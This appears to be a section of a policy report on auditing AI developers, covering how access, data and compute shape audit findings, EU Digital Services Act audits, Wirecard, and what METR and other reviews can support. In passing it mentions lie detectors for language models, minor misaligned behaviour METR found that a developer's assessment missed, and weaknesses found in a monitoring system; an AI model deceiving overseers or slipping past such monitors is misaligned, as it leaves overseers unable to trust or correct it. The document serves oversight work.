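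### What access, data and computing power can buy

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho tested how these three resources trade off. They trained small neural networks to audit other models, varying how much of the audited model's internal workings each network could see, how many queries it could make, and how large it was.

The most useful resource depended on the question. More queries and a larger auditing network helped a lot in estimating whether a model treated two groups differently, while internal access helped little. This makes sense because unequal treatment shows up in the model's answers.

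Internal access determined whether an audit could detect a developer that secretly substituted the model's response to a different input. An auditing network given only the final answers did no better than guessing, regardless of its size or how many queries it made.

Detecting language models' lies fell between the two. The researchers scored the networks on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network trained on 3,000 conversations without internal access scored 0.90. A network also given the model's last internal layer scored 0.92 when trained on only 100 conversations and 0.98 when trained on the 3,000. Adding further layers improved the score by almost nothing on average.

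Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify a combination of access, data and computing power for each type of audit. That lets auditors and developers negotiate, because a company that won't expose a model's internals could sometimes offer more queries instead. The AALs are less flexible because each higher level mostly increases all kinds of access at once.

The study didn't test governance records, though it suggests extending the method to documents and logs. The substitution experiment is still a helpful comparison for auditing decisions. If a company controls which records an auditor sees, she may learn little more from a large set than from a small one. With a complete index, even a small sample could be informative.

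### Whether the levels measure effort or truth

A sceptic could object that these scales measure an auditor's effort rather than her accuracy. The AALs specify how long an audit lasts, what types of access it includes and what kinds of staff it needs, but nobody has shown how much less often an AAL-2 audit is wrong than an AAL-1 audit. A company could also advertise its level as if it were a safety grade. Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor, but a customer who sees only "AAL-3" in a press release may not realise this.

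Some of Goyal and colleagues' results support the objection. With full access and the most data, their lie detectors scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but averaged only 0.67 on other kinds. For some models and some kinds of lies, more access made the detector worse, possibly because it had learned details specific to its training examples. A human auditor can make a similar mistake if she spends months learning how one team hides problems and then looks for the same signs everywhere.

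The levels are useful because they limit what an auditor can claim. An auditor who saw no message threads can't know that nobody objected in one, however good her judgment is, and a scale that stops her from claiming that nobody did prevents a real error. The objection is correct that the levels can't guarantee that an auditor with every thread will read them properly.

Auditors could also report more direct measures of how much they saw than hours or access, such as METR's estimate of how much of the agents' activity its transcripts covered. A company's board could go further by planting a few fictional overrides in the records without telling the auditor, then publishing how many the auditor found. Lawsuits will be a harsher test, because they sometimes reveal what an earlier auditor missed.

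### Published opinions limited by access

The closest legal precedent for auditing how technology companies manage risk is the EU's Digital Services Act. It requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. Under Article 37, the auditor checks whether the company has met its obligations, including the duty to assess and reduce risks to society. The company must answer the auditor's questions and give access to all relevant data and premises. The European Commission's detailed rules require the auditor to provide reasonable assurance.

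Under the Act, an audit opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative, which differs from the accountants' categories. An auditor who can't examine something must explain why. A negative opinion means the auditor found that the company failed to comply, so it doesn't indicate a lack of access. There seems to be no official count of audits limited by missing evidence. Such a count would be hard to compile, because an auditor can judge most of a platform's obligations and leave one without a conclusion.

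In the first round of reports, published in late 2024, some auditors gave no conclusion on obligations that the Commission was already investigating. An open investigation doesn't stop auditors from reading a platform's records, so they seem to have been reluctant to contradict the regulator rather than short of evidence. As a result, readers got no independent opinion on some of the matters that worried the Commission most. An AI audit law could prevent this by requiring auditors to report their evidence even when they leave the legal conclusion to the regulator.

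The Act handles redactions better than most AI contracts do. A platform can remove confidential or security-sensitive passages from the public version of the report, but it must send the full report, along with its reasons for the removals, to the Commission and its national regulator.

Wirecard, a German payments company, shows how badly readers can misunderstand an opinion limited by access. After press allegations of fraud, Wirecard hired the accounting firm KPMG for a special audit. In April 2020, before the report came out, the company announced that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence of the alleged accounting manipulation. But KPMG wrote in the report that it could not establish whether much of the revenue from Wirecard's outside partners existed, partly because it had not received the necessary documents. Two months later Wirecard's regular auditor, Ernst & Young, refused to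 approve the accounts because it could not confirm €1.9 billion in cash, and the company collapsed.

In its announcement, Wirecard used the language of limited assurance for a result that was closer to a disclaimer. An AI developer could similarly announce that its auditor found no evidence of an improper override, when the auditor never saw the messages in which people argued about releases.

Auditors can lack evidence even when nobody is hiding it. Auditors of the US Defense Department disclaimed an opinion every year from its first full audit in 2018 through 2025, largely because the department's records and accounting systems were too poor to support one. The overseers of the Huawei centre similarly limited their assurance, partly because the company's software process was too unreliable to check. An auditor would face the same problem at an AI developer that keeps no minutes of its launch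 meetings, even if the developer granted all her requests.

### What the AI reviews so far support

Reviewers of an AI developer can make two different claims. One is that the developer's argument follows from the evidence the reviewers saw. To support it, they need the argument, the evidence behind it and enough expertise to find flaws. The other is that the developer follows its own policy. To support that, they need a complete list of decisions, a sample they chose themselves, and records of what people actually did.

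| Engagement | "The argument follows from what we saw" | "The developer follows its policy" |
|---|---|---|
| METR on the pilot sabotage report, 2025 | Yes, relying partly on Anthropic's answers | No |
| METR on the Opus 4.6 report, March 2026 | Yes for the main conclusion; weaker for several supporting claims | No |
| METR on automated R&D, May 2026 | No; METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence | No |
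| METR on four companies, early 2026 | Not the question; METR reached its own view of the risk | No |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring system, summer 2026 | Not the question; they found weaknesses in one control | No |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack, August 2026 | Not the question; they described what the agents did | No; safeguards were out of scope |
| Jurkovic and colleagues on misalignment, October 2026 | At most for the internal version of the report | No |
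| METR on automated R&D, November 2026 | Yes for the overall level of risk, with much more evidence | No |
| Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Possibly, for the claims and tests in scope | No |

The March 2026 review is an example of the first kind of claim. METR thought Anthropic's report generally represented its evidence clearly, but questioned the strength of its reasoning in several places. It also noted some minor misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more. A reader can learn from the review how well Anthropic argued its case, but not whether its managers usually follow the company's rules.

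None of these engagements supports the second claim, and none of the reviewers said that it did, but readers may still infer it if METR agrees that a model poses little risk. That agreement doesn't show that the company handled the release properly, because a company can break its own rules and release a model that turns out to be harmless.

METR and Redwood's monitoring test came closer than most to the second claim because it checked whether a control worked, but compliance also depends on what managers do with the control's alerts. The annual audit in Illinois is the first upcoming audit that should routinely examine compliance.

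### A model scope paragraph

The auditor needs to put her limits where readers will see them, next to the opinion. For the developer with 400 routine decisions, the paragraph could read:

> We examined whether the developer followed its written release procedure for 400 routine release decisions in 2026. Before we began, we decided that improper overrides in more than 5% of decisions would be material. We asked for the record of every decision, the related message threads, the risk committee's minutes, and interviews with twelve people we named. We compared the developer's list of decisions with its deployment logs and found nothing missing. The developer refused us 40 records and their threads, all concerning one minor product. It cited legal advice for 31 and gave no reason for the other nine. We drew 60 of the remaining 360 decisions at random, read their records and threads, and found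 no improper override. At 95% confidence, no more than 16 of those 360 decisions involved one. The developer removed two paragraphs of legal advice from the minutes. It let us interview seven of the twelve people we named and five others it chose. It also removed a supplier's name from this report, which does not affect our opinion. In our opinion, except for the possible effects of what the 40 refused records might show, the developer followed its release procedure for these decisions in all material respects.

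The opinion is qualified because the 40 records concern one minor product. If they were spread across the company, or were the cases in which the safety team objected, the auditor would have to change the last sentence to say that the 40 records were so significant that she could not obtain enough evidence and expressed no opinion. An auditor following the American rule might disclaim an opinion even if the records concerned only one minor product, because the company imposed the limit.

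Each gap removes a particular claim. The table begins with the gaps in the example and adds others that are common at AI developers.

| Gap | Claim it removes |
|---|---|
| 40 records refused | That the developer followed its procedure for that product |
| Legal advice removed from minutes | That the committee acted on its lawyers' warnings, or that it received none |
| Five interviewees chosen by the company | That staff in general felt free to object |
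| Supplier's name removed from the report | None |
| No access to message threads | That nobody objected informally |
| No signed statement that the minutes are complete | That the board never discussed a problem |
| No test of the live monitoring system | That the system works, as opposed to existing on paper |
| Records chosen by the company | Any claim about records outside the selection |

The supplier's name belongs in the paragraph even though it removes no claim, because including it shows readers that the auditor considered its effect. A financial auditor's report need not mention an obstacle if alternative work satisfied her, according to *AI 23*, the PCAOB's official interpretation of the American standard ("AI" here stands for "auditing interpretation"). Auditors of AI developers would do better to mention even the refusals they overcame, at least for now, because later auditors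 will want to know what each developer refuses.

A right like Transluce's to publish the requests that OpenAI declined would let an auditor disclose some of the gaps in her access. Her contract should let her publish the whole list, even if the company can remove confidential details from it. She should settle this before she starts work, because a company that has just refused to show her 40 records has little reason to let her publish that number.
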